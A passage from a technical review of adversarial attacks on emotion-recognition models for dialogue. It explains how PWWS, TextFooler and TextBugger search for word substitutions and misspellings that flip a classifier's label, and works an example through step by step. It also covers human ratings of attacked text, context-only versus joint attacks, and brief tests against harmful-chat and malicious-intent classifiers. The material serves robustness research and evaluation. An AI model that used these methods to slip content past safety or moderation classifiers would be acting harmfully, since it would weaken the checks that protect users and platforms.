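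Misspellings are easier to judge. A person reads "I'm so hapyp" as "I'm so happy", and Morris and colleagues accept such changes as long as readers can recover the original words. A classifier built on a fixed list of word vectors may have no vector for "hapyp" and so lose the most informative word in the utterance. If it then predicts the wrong emotion, that is a real error. But some spellings carry emotion, so shortening "Nooooo" to "No" could change the label.

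When a speaker is sarcastic, the sentiment of a word can differ from the speaker's emotion. Suppose one person says "Our flight's been cancelled" and another, who is frustrated, answers "Great." Replacing "Great" with "Wonderful" would keep both the sarcasm and the label. "Terrible" would also keep the label, although it means the opposite of "great". A synonym for a different sense of "great", such as "large", would make the reply meaningless. TextFooler made a similar replacement when it changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

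Changing the context can also change the correct label, as with Estelle's question to Joey. If the first speaker says "Our flight's on time after all" instead, the same "Great." expresses joy. Such a change is harder to detect automatically than a change to the target, because the old and new target utterances are identical.

### Reversing the mood of the neighbours

Ghosal and colleagues reversed the sentiment of neighbouring utterances on a large scale. They trained T5, a pretrained text-to-text language model, on sentence pairs from Yelp business reviews to reverse a sentence's sentiment while keeping its content. As in their replacement test, they changed only bcLSTM's test dialogues. For each target, they reversed the neighbours within a window of 3, 5 or 10 utterances. Neighbours labelled happy, joy or excited became negative, and those labelled sad, angry, frustrated, disgust or fear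 became positive. They left neutral neighbours and the target unchanged.

| Utterances in the window | IEMOCAP, weighted F1 | DailyDialog, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.90 | 41.16 |
| 5 before | 58.28 | 36.13 |
| 5 after | 59.92 | 38.12 |
| 5 on each side | 51.96 | 33.20 |
| 10 before | 55.58 | – |
| 10 after | 57.16 | – |
| 10 on each side | 46.28 | – |

Reversing ten utterances on each side lowered F1 on IEMOCAP by 15.6 points, more than the combined loss of 11.1 points from reversing each side separately. When only one side was reversed, the model could apparently still get much of the original mood from the other.

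One reason to call the model fragile is that the words of the target utterance had not changed. Those words are often informative, since a classifier that uses nothing else scores 51.08, yet bcLSTM scored lower than that with ten reversed utterances on each side. It is also unlikely that bcLSTM changed its predictions because the story had changed. In the replacement test, unrelated lines of the same emotion destroyed the story but lowered the score by only two points.

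Awkward wording in the rewritten lines can hardly explain the 15.6-point loss on IEMOCAP either, because unrelated lines lowered the score there by only two points. T5 had learned from reviews and could damage a line of dialogue. In an example from the paper, a speaker who has always gone hunting or fishing on vacation apologises that this bothers the listener. The rewritten version drops the apology and says the speaker has always "gone here" and had great fishing. Awkward wording might explain the loss on DailyDialog, where unrelated lines of the same emotion lowered the score by 11 points, more than the 8 points that bcLSTM lost through reversal.

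Alternatively, bcLSTM may have responded properly to changed evidence. The reversal also altered the target speaker's own turns, and in IEMOCAP a speaker's earlier mood is good evidence of the present one. "I guess so" probably sounds frustrated from a man who has complained for ten turns, but a reader might call it neutral or happy if he has been cheerful. Ghosal and colleagues scored the model against the original labels and did not describe having human readers check them.

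They did apply the condition to the target, leaving its sentiment unchanged because it would have been illogical to compare a reversed sentiment with the original label. The same reasoning applies less strongly to the neighbours, since they are only part of the evidence about the target.

Suppose a model's answers match the original labels for 62 of 100 targets before the reversal, and for 46 of those 62 afterwards. If the reversal changed the correct label for ten of the other 16, and the model gave the new correct label for all ten, it made only six new mistakes. If the reversal also changed the correct label for some of the 46, the model is wrong about those, but the experiment counts them as right.

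The original label probably still fits some targets but not others. Labelling "I'm furious with you" as happy because the neighbouring utterances are cheerful would be a mistake, but a new label for "I guess so" might be correct. The loss of 15.6 points therefore shows how strongly the surrounding mood affects bcLSTM's predictions, which is what Ghosal and colleagues wanted to find out, but it isn't an error rate. To measure that, people would have to relabel the targets in the reversed dialogues.

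### Disagreement about the correct label

People often disagree even about unchanged dialogues. As the section on datasets noted, Fleiss' kappa is 0.43 for MELD and 0.4 for IEMOCAP. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of annotators who choose the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Based on the label distributions, Pₑ is about 0.3 for MELD and 0.2 for IEMOCAP. Solving for P gives 0.60 and 0.52, so two annotators agreed on the emotion of an utterance little more than half the time. These values are rough because the distributions come from the final labels rather than the annotators' individual choices.

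The final label in MELD is the majority choice of three people. Suppose that 60% of all readers would call an utterance angry and 40% frustrated. A panel of three would choose angry with probability 0.65, so a second panel would choose frustrated about a third of the time even if the text stayed the same. If an edit changes the model's output from angry to frustrated, that is weak evidence of an error on this utterance, but much stronger evidence on one that nearly everyone calls angry.

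A dataset's labels can also be questionable for a whole class. Ghosal and colleagues observed that most of the utterances labeled neutral in DailyDialog did not seem neutral to them. An attack on such an utterance could count as successful even though the model's new prediction is better than the official label.

Edited MELD dialogues are also hard to relabel because the original annotators watched the video and could hear whether "Great" was sarcastic. The edited versions have no video, so new annotators have only the text and may choose a different emotion for that reason alone. A fair check would have them label the unedited transcripts too and compare the two sets of labels.

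### How people judge attacked text

Several groups have asked people to judge the output of word-substitution attacks, mostly on product and film reviews. Some asked whether the changed text kept its meaning, and others asked whether the original label still applied.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. They didn't ask whether the two texts were "similar", as earlier studies often had, because they suspected that people would say yes to any two texts that differed in only a few words. TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 and those of another attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70.

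Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, so most of its original successes had depended on changes that the stricter limits forbid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that some of these changes may have been acceptable. Their raters accepted some replacements that fall below the thresholds Morris and colleagues set.

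Hauser and colleagues asked raters to score single-word replacements made by four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7. For each attack, raters judged 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside a short stretch of text. PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, scored 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it. The replacements were often related to the original word, but in the wrong sense for the sentence.

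Chiang and Lee found the same problem by comparing dictionary senses instead of using human raters. They examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in successful attacks on a classifier of news topics. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, and 75% matched a different sense of the word. In a story about a scientist who analysed a poisoned politician's blood, for example, "blood" became "lineage". Chiang and Lee also found that the sentence-similarity scores that attacks use to filter candidate replacements barely separate antonyms from synonyms. This is a serious weakness in emotion recognition, where replacing "happy" with an antonym can change the correct label.

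Hauser and colleagues extrapolated from their ratings that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in the text was acceptable, and they treated the replacements as independent. Raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's single replacements in context, so a text with three of them would have a 1.4% chance (0.24³) of being valid. Hauser and colleagues consider their estimate generous to the attacks. However, if acceptable replacements tend to occur together in the same texts, the real share of valid attacks is higher than this calculation suggests.

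A politician's "lineage" is nonsense, but the story is still news about a politician, so its topic label may well still be correct. The studies of meaning therefore don't show how often the label changes. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested labels directly by having 378 people judge whether reviews of up to 50 words were positive or negative. Each person received a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, and every altered review had fooled a classifier. The table shows the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues also studied.

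| Attack | Readers who chose the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, 1–4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved by one replacement in context, 1–7 (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 1.85 |

The three measures rank the attacks in the same order, so meaning and label are clearly connected. But readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label about as often as they did unaltered reviews, even though its ratings for meaning were mediocre. With BAE's texts, readers recognised the original sentiment little more often than chance. TextFooler's success rate on reviews is therefore much better evidence of model errors than BAE's.

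Over all nine attacks, readers chose the original label for 71.86% of the altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of them in a different class. This figure includes ordinary disagreement, since readers also missed the official label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. If a share x of the altered texts had truly switched sentiment, and readers were equally reliable on old and new labels, then

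0.7186 = 0.8878 (1 − x) + 0.1122 x

which gives x = 0.22. If the damaged texts had instead become so unclear that readers guessed, the share would be 0.44. Either way, the attacks spoiled the label of a substantial minority of texts.

Annotators in *Double Perturbation* (2021) labelled the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym replacement. They gave the same label both times for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of sentences that an attack had first altered to make the classifier vulnerable. The sample was only 100 attacks, but the figures are close to those of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

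A small perturbation budget does not guarantee that a dialogue keeps its emotion label, because replacing the one word that carries the sentiment can change the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often readers kept the original label, although texts with more changes seemed less natural and less clear.

These label checks used only two classes, positive and negative. Emotion labels are probably easier to change, because a replacement that keeps an utterance positive can still turn "excited" into "happy". Dialogue context may help preserve the label, since a reader can often guess the original word from the surrounding turns. A joint attack reduces this benefit by altering those turns too.

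## How worst-case word changes are found in a dialogue

When Ghosal and colleagues reversed the mood of neighbouring utterances, they made the same kind of change whatever the model predicted. A worst-case attack uses the model's own output to choose its changes. Let D and f mean the same as before, and let y be the target's original label. Let B be the set of all dialogues that the attacker can make from D with the permitted edits and within the perturbation budget. The attacker looks for

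a D′ in B with f(D′) ≠ y

again assuming that y still applies.

### Why the search is greedy

If B is small, the attacker can test every dialogue in it. With n words to choose from, k substitutes for each and at most m changes, the number of candidates is

C(n, 1)·k + C(n, 2)·k² + … + C(n, m)·kᵐ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of n. Up to two changes in an eight-word utterance, with ten substitutes per word, give 2,880 candidates. Adding 40 words of context and allowing twelve changes raises the number to about 7 × 10²², far too many to test.

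Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem by using gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Words cannot be changed in such small steps. Ren, Deng and colleagues point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019) that a slightly shifted word vector is hard to map back to a real word.

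Moving to the nearest real word instead works poorly. In *TextBugger* (2018), Li, Ji and colleagues tried two such gradient methods on three film-review classifiers. The success rates were between 24% and 41%, compared with 80% to 95% for the paper's own attack, also called TextBugger.

Most text attacks use a greedy search. They rank the words by their influence on the prediction, then replace them one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. Because they never undo a replacement, the number of queries grows roughly with the length of the text rather than with the number of possible combinations of replacements.

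A greedy search can miss an adversarial example that exists. Suppose an utterance contains both "thrilled" and "delighted", and either word alone is enough for the model to predict joy. Removing one of them changes almost nothing, so both rank low in importance, although replacing both might change the predicted label. A failed search therefore doesn't prove the model is safe. If the edits preserve the utterance's correct label, true worst-case accuracy is at most the measured after-attack accuracy, and may be much lower.

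### Access to the model

How an attacker ranks the words depends on what it knows about the model. With white-box access, it knows the architecture and all the parameters. Li and colleagues then take the derivative of the correct label's score with respect to each word, which ranks them all without testing the words one at a time.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output. PWWS, TextFooler and the black-box version of TextBugger all need the model's confidence scores as well as its label. If a service returned only the label, a substitution that lowered the probability of joy from 0.80 to 0.60 would look the same as one that had no effect. Queries may also cost money, since companies limit free use of their classifiers, as Li and colleagues note.

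Attacks prepared on one model can work on another. Li and colleagues report that texts made to fool their offline models also fooled several commercial services.

### PWWS

PWWS, the method of Ren and colleagues, stands for probability weighted word saliency. For each word of a text x, it collects synonyms from WordNet. If the word is a name, it adds the most frequent name of the same type from texts with other labels. It then tries each substitute on its own in the original text and picks the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. The drop for word i is

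ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best substitute for word i)

PWWS also measures each word's saliency, which is the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i unknown)

It combines the two into a priority score,

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

and replaces the words in descending order of H until the label changes or no candidates are left. All these scores come from the original text, and PWWS doesn't recompute them after a replacement.

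Ren and colleagues compared this order with simpler ones. On IMDB film reviews, a convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 86.55%. Replacing words from left to right, with the same choice of substitutes, lowered it to 10.00%, and PWWS lowered it to 5.50%. The left-to-right attack changed 15.06% of the words and PWWS only 3.81%, so a good order mainly reduces the number of edits. It should matter more in a short utterance, where the attack may be allowed only one or two edits.

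Mao and colleagues ran all three attacks on ERC models with TextAttack, an open-source Python library. TextAttack's version of PWWS differs slightly from the original. It doesn't swap names, because that would require the whole labelled dataset, and it doesn't change stop words (common words such as "the"). It also doesn't limit the share of words changed unless the user sets a limit.

### TextFooler

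*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which measures a word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also counts the rise in the new label's score. It skips stop words.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler then does the following:

1. It finds up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's vector. The vectors come from earlier work that tuned them for finding synonyms.
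2. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech.
3. It inserts each candidate into the text and discards those that make the text too different, according to a model that compares whole sentences.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops.
5. If none does, it takes the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

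Unlike PWWS, TextFooler tests each candidate in the text with earlier replacements already made, so it can account for how edits combine. In the published pseudocode, step 3 also compares the candidate with this partly changed text, although the paper's description refers to the original. If an implementation followed the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass the filter but together move the text far from the original.

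Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on several datasets. Among their classification datasets, MR is the closest to utterances in length, with short film reviews averaging 20 words. The attack reduced accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries per text. IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, took 1,134 queries.

### TextBugger

TextBugger adds misspellings to synonym replacement. It can make five kinds of edit to a word, shown here with examples from Li and colleagues:

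| Edit | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | foolish | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | foolish | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | foolish | fooilsh |
| Use a similar-looking character or a nearby key | foolish | fo0lish |
| Use one of the five nearest words by GloVe vector | foolish | silly |

The misspellings exploit classifiers with a fixed vocabulary, which treat "folish" as an unknown word. For each word, the attack tries all five edits and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. The attack fails if the changed text's similarity to the original falls to 0.8 or less.

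The black-box version first classifies each sentence on its own. It discards those that don't get the same label as the full text, then starts with the one that gets that label with the highest confidence. This reduces the number of queries on a long review, but it is poorly suited to dialogue because, in a joint attack, it would skip every context turn whose own predicted emotion differed from the target's, even if that turn strongly influenced the target's predicted emotion.

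Li and colleagues also changed 10% of the words at random, without choosing the words or the edits by their effect. The success rate was at most 2.7%. Random synonyms had a much larger effect when Ren and colleagues kept replacing words until the label changed, which lowered the same network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 45.36%. An attack can make up for poor choices with more edits, so a success rate means little unless the number of edits allowed is also given.

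TextBugger changed between 4% and 10% of words in Li and colleagues' white-box tests. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes another attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of words on average in its own tests, and argues that TextBugger's success rate is therefore overestimated. Limiting changes to 25% of words would rule out most of these heavily altered texts.

### A worked search

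This example dialogue and its probabilities are invented. Anna tells Ben, "The landlord finally returned our deposit." Ben answers, "That's great news." Anna then says, "I'm really happy about it." The last utterance is the target, and its label is joy. The model gives joy a probability of 0.80 and neutral 0.12.

The attacker runs PWWS as a joint attack, so all 14 words count as input. Suppose five of them have two usable synonyms each and the others have none. The softmax denominator is the same for every word, so the order in which PWWS replaces words depends only on e^S · ΔP.

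| Word | Turn | Joy if the word is unknown | S | Best substitute | Joy after substitution | ΔP | e^S · ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | glad | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.284 |
| great | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | splendid | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.269 |
| finally | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | eventually | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.122 |
| news | 2 | 0.79 | 0.01 | tidings | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| really | 3 | 0.78 | 0.02 | truly | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.041 |

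Replacing "great" lowers the probability of joy slightly more than replacing "happy" does, but "happy" is replaced first because its saliency is higher. Saliency has only a mild effect. The difference of 0.15 gives "happy" 1.16 times the weight of "great", which is just enough to reverse their order.

The search now makes the replacements one after another:

| Dialogue after | Joy | Neutral | Prediction |
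|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.80 | 0.12 | joy |
| happy → glad | 0.60 | 0.30 | joy |
| great → splendid | 0.47 | 0.42 | joy |
| finally → eventually | 0.40 | 0.48 | neutral |

In the changed dialogue, the landlord eventually returned the deposit, Ben calls it splendid news and Anna is really glad about it. A reader would still say Anna is happy, so the model has made a mistake. The attack used three edits, within its budget of four (25% of 14 words, rounded up). It needed at most 28 queries: one for the original dialogue, 14 for saliency, ten for the substitutes and three for the combined changes.

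A target-only attack on the same model could replace only "happy" and "really". If replacing both left joy at 0.57 and neutral at 0.32, the attack would fail because the model would still predict joy.

The search also shows how a greedy method can miss a better solution. "Splendid tidings" is an odd phrase, and those two replacements alone might have been enough to change the label. PWWS never tests them without other changes, because it has already replaced "happy" and "finally" by the time it reaches "news".

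### Which turns the attacker can change

A dialogue, unlike an isolated text, allows a context-only attack, which edits the neighbouring utterances and leaves the target utterance unchanged. Such an attack would test a model's dependence on context most directly, because any change in the prediction could not come from changes to the target. Mao and colleagues ran target-only and joint attacks but report no context-only ones.

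Existing tools can carry out all three forms of attack. TextAttack has a setting that forbids edits to a chosen part of the input, such as the premise in a sentence-pair task. If a program passes the target and the context as separate parts, forbidding edits to the context gives a target-only attack, and forbidding edits to the target gives a context-only attack. However, a model's own software can prevent some of these attacks. Mao and colleagues attacked CoG-BART and TodKat only through the target because the two were incompatible with changes to the context.

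Each form suits a different attacker. Someone hiding their own emotion can edit the target utterance and their own earlier turns, while the other speaker can edit only the context. Editing every turn requires access to the stored transcript.

An attacker searching a finished transcript also has an advantage over a participant in a live chat. The attacker chooses the wording of an early turn knowing all the later turns, and assumes that those turns stay the same. In a real conversation, Anna might have answered differently if Ben had said "splendid tidings", and a participant would have to choose each message before seeing the reply. A score from a joint attack on a transcript is therefore a better guide to tampering with stored text than to manipulation during a live chat.

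bcLSTM reads a dialogue in both directions, so an edit to the sixth turn can change the label of the third. Later turns don't affect the labels of earlier ones in the forward-only version that Ghosal and colleagues tested, or in Mao and colleagues' model, FATRER, which masks later turns. If a company uses a bidirectional model to analyse a public thread afterwards, a hostile reply could change the emotion that the model assigns to the message above it. This risk doesn't arise during a live chat, because the reply doesn't exist yet when the model labels the message.

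### One edit and several labels

Anna's "glad" and Ben's "splendid" may affect more labels than the one under attack, because a context module passes the change on to other utterances.

In FATRER, an edited turn can reach later utterances by two routes. BERT reads each utterance together with the same speaker's earlier ones, so the edited turn appears in the BERT input for all of that speaker's later utterances. A Transformer then processes BERT's outputs for the whole conversation, which carries the edit to the other speaker's later utterances. A realistic attack has to change the turn everywhere it appears, because changing it only in the input for the target utterance would give the model two versions of the same turn.

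An attacker might want to change one label or as many as possible. In the second case, the aim is to find a single D′ that maximises the number of utterances j for which

fⱼ(D′) ≠ yⱼ

Finding a single edited version of a dialogue that changes as many labels as possible is harder than attacking each target separately. Suppose that a dialogue has ten correctly labelled utterances, and that separate attacks succeed on six of them. The six edited versions may be incompatible, for example because one replaces "great" with "splendid" and another has to keep "great". The best single version might change only three labels. Accuracy after the attack would then be 40% if the attacker can edit the dialogue anew for each target, but an attacker who can alter the transcript only once could not lower it below 70%.

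### Counting the budget

A limit of 25% sounds the same for every attack, but its effect depends on what counts as the input. TextAttack joins all parts of an input into one string and counts the words of the whole. In TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints*, the number of words that may change is

m = ⌈p · n⌉

where n is the number of words in that string, p is the permitted share and the brackets mean rounding up. No separate limit applies to each turn. The table assumes turns of eight words.

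| Context included in the input | Words in the input | Words that may change at 25% | Largest share of the target that may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 turn | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 turns | 48 | 12 | 100% |
| 25 turns | 208 | 52 | 100% |

With only three turns of context, the attacker may change eight words, enough to replace the entire target. The last row is realistic for IEMOCAP, whose test dialogues average 52 utterances. Near the end of such a dialogue, FATRER's input for one target could include about 25 earlier utterances by the same speaker.

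TextAttack rounds the 25% limit up to a whole number of words, so it allows one change in any utterance of up to four words, even "Yeah". In the many MELD utterances this short, that one change alters between a quarter of the words and all of them. TextAttack's other limit on the share of words has a similar effect, because by default it always permits at least one change.

The count can also overstate how many words changed, because TextAttack compares the original and changed texts position by position. If TextBugger turns "happy" into "hap py", every later word shifts by one place, and nearly all of them count as changed. Under a 25% limit, such a split would usually be possible only near the end of the input, so a target placed last would be easier to attack this way than one placed first.

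Mao and colleagues let all three attacks change "up to 25% of words per input". They don't say whether a joint attack had one limit for the target and context combined or a separate limit for each utterance. If they used a combined limit, as TextAttack usually does, their joint attacks could change many more words than their target-only attacks, and could make all of those changes in the target. Any extra damage from a joint attack could then come from the greater number of edits or from the model's reliance on context. An experiment could separate these causes by allowing the same number of changes in both attacks and limiting the share made in each turn.

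Attacks can also be limited by the number of queries they make to the model. For their main comparison, Mao and colleagues tuned the attacks so that each model received about the same number of queries on average. In another experiment, on IEMOCAP, they let PWWS use as many queries as it needed in joint attacks, and it used about 800 against FATRER. Someone with a copy of the model could easily run that many, but a participant who tested 800 versions of a conversation on a company's service would probably attract attention.

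### Attacks written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole phrase or turn, which PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger cannot do. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) also goes beyond single words, spreading its edits across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents so that the result reads naturally. Limiting the number of changed words makes less sense for such attacks, since a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. The attacker would need to limit the change in meaning instead, but automatic measures of meaning are unreliable.

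Rewriting text with a language model has not always produced stronger attacks. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on keeping toxic content out of chatbot training data, tested PromptAttack, which asks a language model to rewrite a context and its response so that a classifier misjudges the pair. *Optimus* used this method because other researchers had argued that attacks designed for older classifiers fail against those based on large language models, but the rewritten pairs were not very effective.

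*Calling the Bluff* (2026), which trains a classifier to detect harmful chats, contains the closest recent test of an older attack on dialogue. TextFooler had a success rate of only 6% on a sample of 500 test dialogues, compared with the 87% that Jin and colleagues' figures imply against BERT on short film reviews. Simpler changes also had little effect. Replacing half of the content words with pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters) lowered the F1 for distinguishing harmful from harmless chats by 0.0014.

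These results are encouraging for the newer classifier, but a weak attack would also produce a low number. Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for English, with English word vectors and an English part-of-speech tagger, so it may find fewer good substitutes in Chinese. Harm may also be harder to disguise than emotion, because a harmful chat usually contains many signs of its purpose, while a single word can determine whether an utterance is labelled joy or neutral.

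Language models can also generate altered context for training. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) trains one model to write variants of the examples that a malicious-intent classifier retrieves for reference, so that the classifier learns to handle them. The classifier's context is these retrieved examples rather than neighbouring turns, but the same method could produce variants of earlier turns for ERC, provided that the target utterance's label was still correct.

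None of these four papers tests an attack that changes an utterance's predicted emotion by altering the turns around it. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that the errors of all their untuned language models were concentrated in utterances with negations, exclamations and interjections, so such an attack might begin there. Word-substitution attacks mostly miss these features. TextFooler skips stop words, which include many negations, and TextAttack does not change punctuation, so neither would turn "Great!" into "Great." A language model could easily make that change. But Ben Khalifa and colleagues attribute many of the errors to ambiguous labels, and when a label is ambiguous, a changed prediction is weak evidence of a mistake.

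## Whether reliance on local context makes models fragile

A model that reads the neighbouring utterances gives an attacker more text to alter, but it also has other evidence to use when an attack damages the target utterance. Mao and colleagues emphasise the first effect and argue that ERC models are fragile because they depend too much on local context. In tests by Ghosal and colleagues, however, context usually made a classifier harder to mislead.

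### The argument for fragility

The argument has four steps:

1. ERC models take much of their evidence from the local context.
2. Attackers make their changes there.
3. The changed words shift the representation from which the model computes its label, and a large enough shift changes the label.
4. Information from outside the changed text would stay the same, so a model that also used such information should make fewer errors.

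Mao and colleagues call this outside information a "global view", and their own model gets it from a representation built on the whole vocabulary.

They use "local" broadly, contrasting the words of a conversation with the whole vocabulary, so the target utterance counts as local too. A classifier that reads only the target therefore depends entirely on local text, and steps 2 and 3 apply to it as well. The claim about neighbours is narrower, and testing it requires comparing models that use neighbouring utterances to different degrees.

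The first step is more plausible for IEMOCAP than for MELD. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* reports that unbroken runs of one emotion average 7.4 utterances in a four-label version of IEMOCAP and 1.7 in MELD. A model can therefore gain a lot on IEMOCAP just by copying the emotion of neighbouring utterances, and an attacker who disguises that emotion can remove the gain.

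### Attacks on DialogueTRM

The main evidence comes from attacks on a text-only version of DialogueTRM, which is also the base of FATRER. Mao and colleagues ran target-only and joint versions of PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger against this model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attack | IEMOCAP, target-only | IEMOCAP, joint | MELD, target-only | MELD, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.41 | 68.41 | 64.60 | 64.60 |
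| PWWS | 42.77 | 4.10 | 28.91 | 11.09 |
| TextFooler | 22.38 | 7.00 | 11.29 | 4.95 |
| TextBugger | 38.61 | 6.50 | 35.54 | 23.38 |

On IEMOCAP, PWWS turned about 37% of the model's correct answers into errors when it could change only the target utterance, and about 94% when it could also change the context. On MELD, the rates were about 55% and 83%. Changing the context as well left accuracy on IEMOCAP at 4.10%, far below random guessing among six labels, because the attack keeps searching until the answer is wrong.

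In all three attacks, the target-only version succeeded more often on MELD than on IEMOCAP, but letting the attacker also change the context did more additional damage on IEMOCAP. The joint attacks removed 69% to 90% of the accuracy that the target-only attacks had left on IEMOCAP, and 34% to 62% on MELD. This fits the idea that a model is most vulnerable where it gets most of its information, since ERC models usually gain much more from context on IEMOCAP than on MELD.

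The edit budget could produce the same pattern. If the 25% limit covered the whole input, the joint attacks could make many more edits in a long IEMOCAP dialogue than in a short MELD scene. In the target-only attacks, rounding up favored the attacker on MELD's many very short utterances.

TextFooler's results also show that an attacker can do a lot of damage without changing the context. On MELD, changing the target alone lowered accuracy by 53 points. Changing the context as well lowered it by only six more, though little accuracy was left to lose by then. Excessive dependence on neighbouring utterances can hardly be the main reason for the first 53-point drop, since the neighbours had not changed.

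A joint attacker can leave the context alone, so it can make any edit that a target-only attacker can. With a perfect search and the same limit on edits to the target, the joint attack would therefore always do at least as much damage. Some extra damage from the joint attack was to be expected, so only its size is informative.

The scores being compared may also come from different samples. All 27 target-only scores that Mao and colleagues report for IEMOCAP are multiples of 1/505 (42.77%, for example, is 216 out of 505), which suggests that they attacked about 505 of the 1,623 test utterances. DialogueTRM's joint scores on IEMOCAP don't fit that number, so those attacks probably used a different sample. Chance differences between samples of this size could account for a few points, but not for the gap of nearly 39 points under PWWS.

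### Context as protection

Ghosal and colleagues compared the context-free GloVe CNN with bcLSTM. They altered three or four words in each target utterance, either replacing them with words RoBERTa predicted for the gaps or misspelling them, and left the neighbouring utterances unchanged. Scores are weighted F1 on IEMOCAP and macro F1 on DailyDialog.

| Change to the target | IEMOCAP, CNN | IEMOCAP, bcLSTM | DailyDialog, CNN | DailyDialog, bcLSTM |
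|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.08 | 61.90 | 38.72 | 41.16 |
| Words replaced | 39.19 | 58.08 | 23.82 | 37.16 |
| Words misspelled | 44.68 | 53.91 | 22.70 | 30.42 |

Replacing words reduced the CNN's score on IEMOCAP by 23% and bcLSTM's by only 6%. On DailyDialog, the scores fell by 38% and 10%. bcLSTM also lost less on four other tasks, such as recognising what a customer wants or how someone tries to persuade another person. Across all six tasks and both kinds of change, bcLSTM lost a smaller share of its score than the CNN in 11 of 12 cases.

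The exception is misspelling on IEMOCAP, where both models lost about 13% of their scores. bcLSTM lost 8.0 points and the CNN 6.4, although bcLSTM still scored higher afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues do not explain this result. It does not hold for misspelling in general, because on DailyDialog the CNN lost 41% and bcLSTM 26%. Scores on IEMOCAP vary by about 1.3 points between training runs, so the small difference between the two losses may be chance, but chance is less likely to explain why bcLSTM was not clearly more robust than the CNN.

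According to the paper, contextual models are harder to fool because the surrounding utterances carry information about the target's meaning. If someone garbles "thrilled" in "I'm thrilled about the job", a friend's reply of "Congratulations!" still suggests joy to the model, as it would to a reader.

The same results could also arise because the model relies little on the target utterance. A classifier that ignored the target and always predicted the conversation's prevailing emotion would be immune to every target-only attack. On IEMOCAP, bcLSTM behaves partly like this, since neighbouring utterances with a different emotion could change its prediction for an unchanged target. Low reliance on the target may therefore explain both its robustness to target edits and its weakness to context edits.

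The two explanations predict different errors. If bcLSTM uses the meaning of the replies, context should protect targets even where the speaker's emotion changes. If it copies the emotion of nearby utterances, context should protect targets that continue the previous emotion, but do little for the others or push them towards the wrong label. The published attack scores combine both kinds of utterance, but anyone with the original test set and labels could score them separately.

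### Damage to the target and its context together

Ghosal and colleagues also changed the neighbours alone, and then the neighbours and the target together. They again altered three or four words per changed utterance on average, so the target received about as many edits in the joint condition as in the target-only one. Mao and colleagues do not guarantee this for their joint attacks. The table shows how many points of weighted F1 bcLSTM lost on IEMOCAP.

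| Change | Neighbours on each side | Context only | Target only | Sum of the two | Both changed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 3 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Misspelling | 5 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 17.6 |
| Misspelling | 10 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
| Replacement | 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Replacement | 5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Replacement | 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

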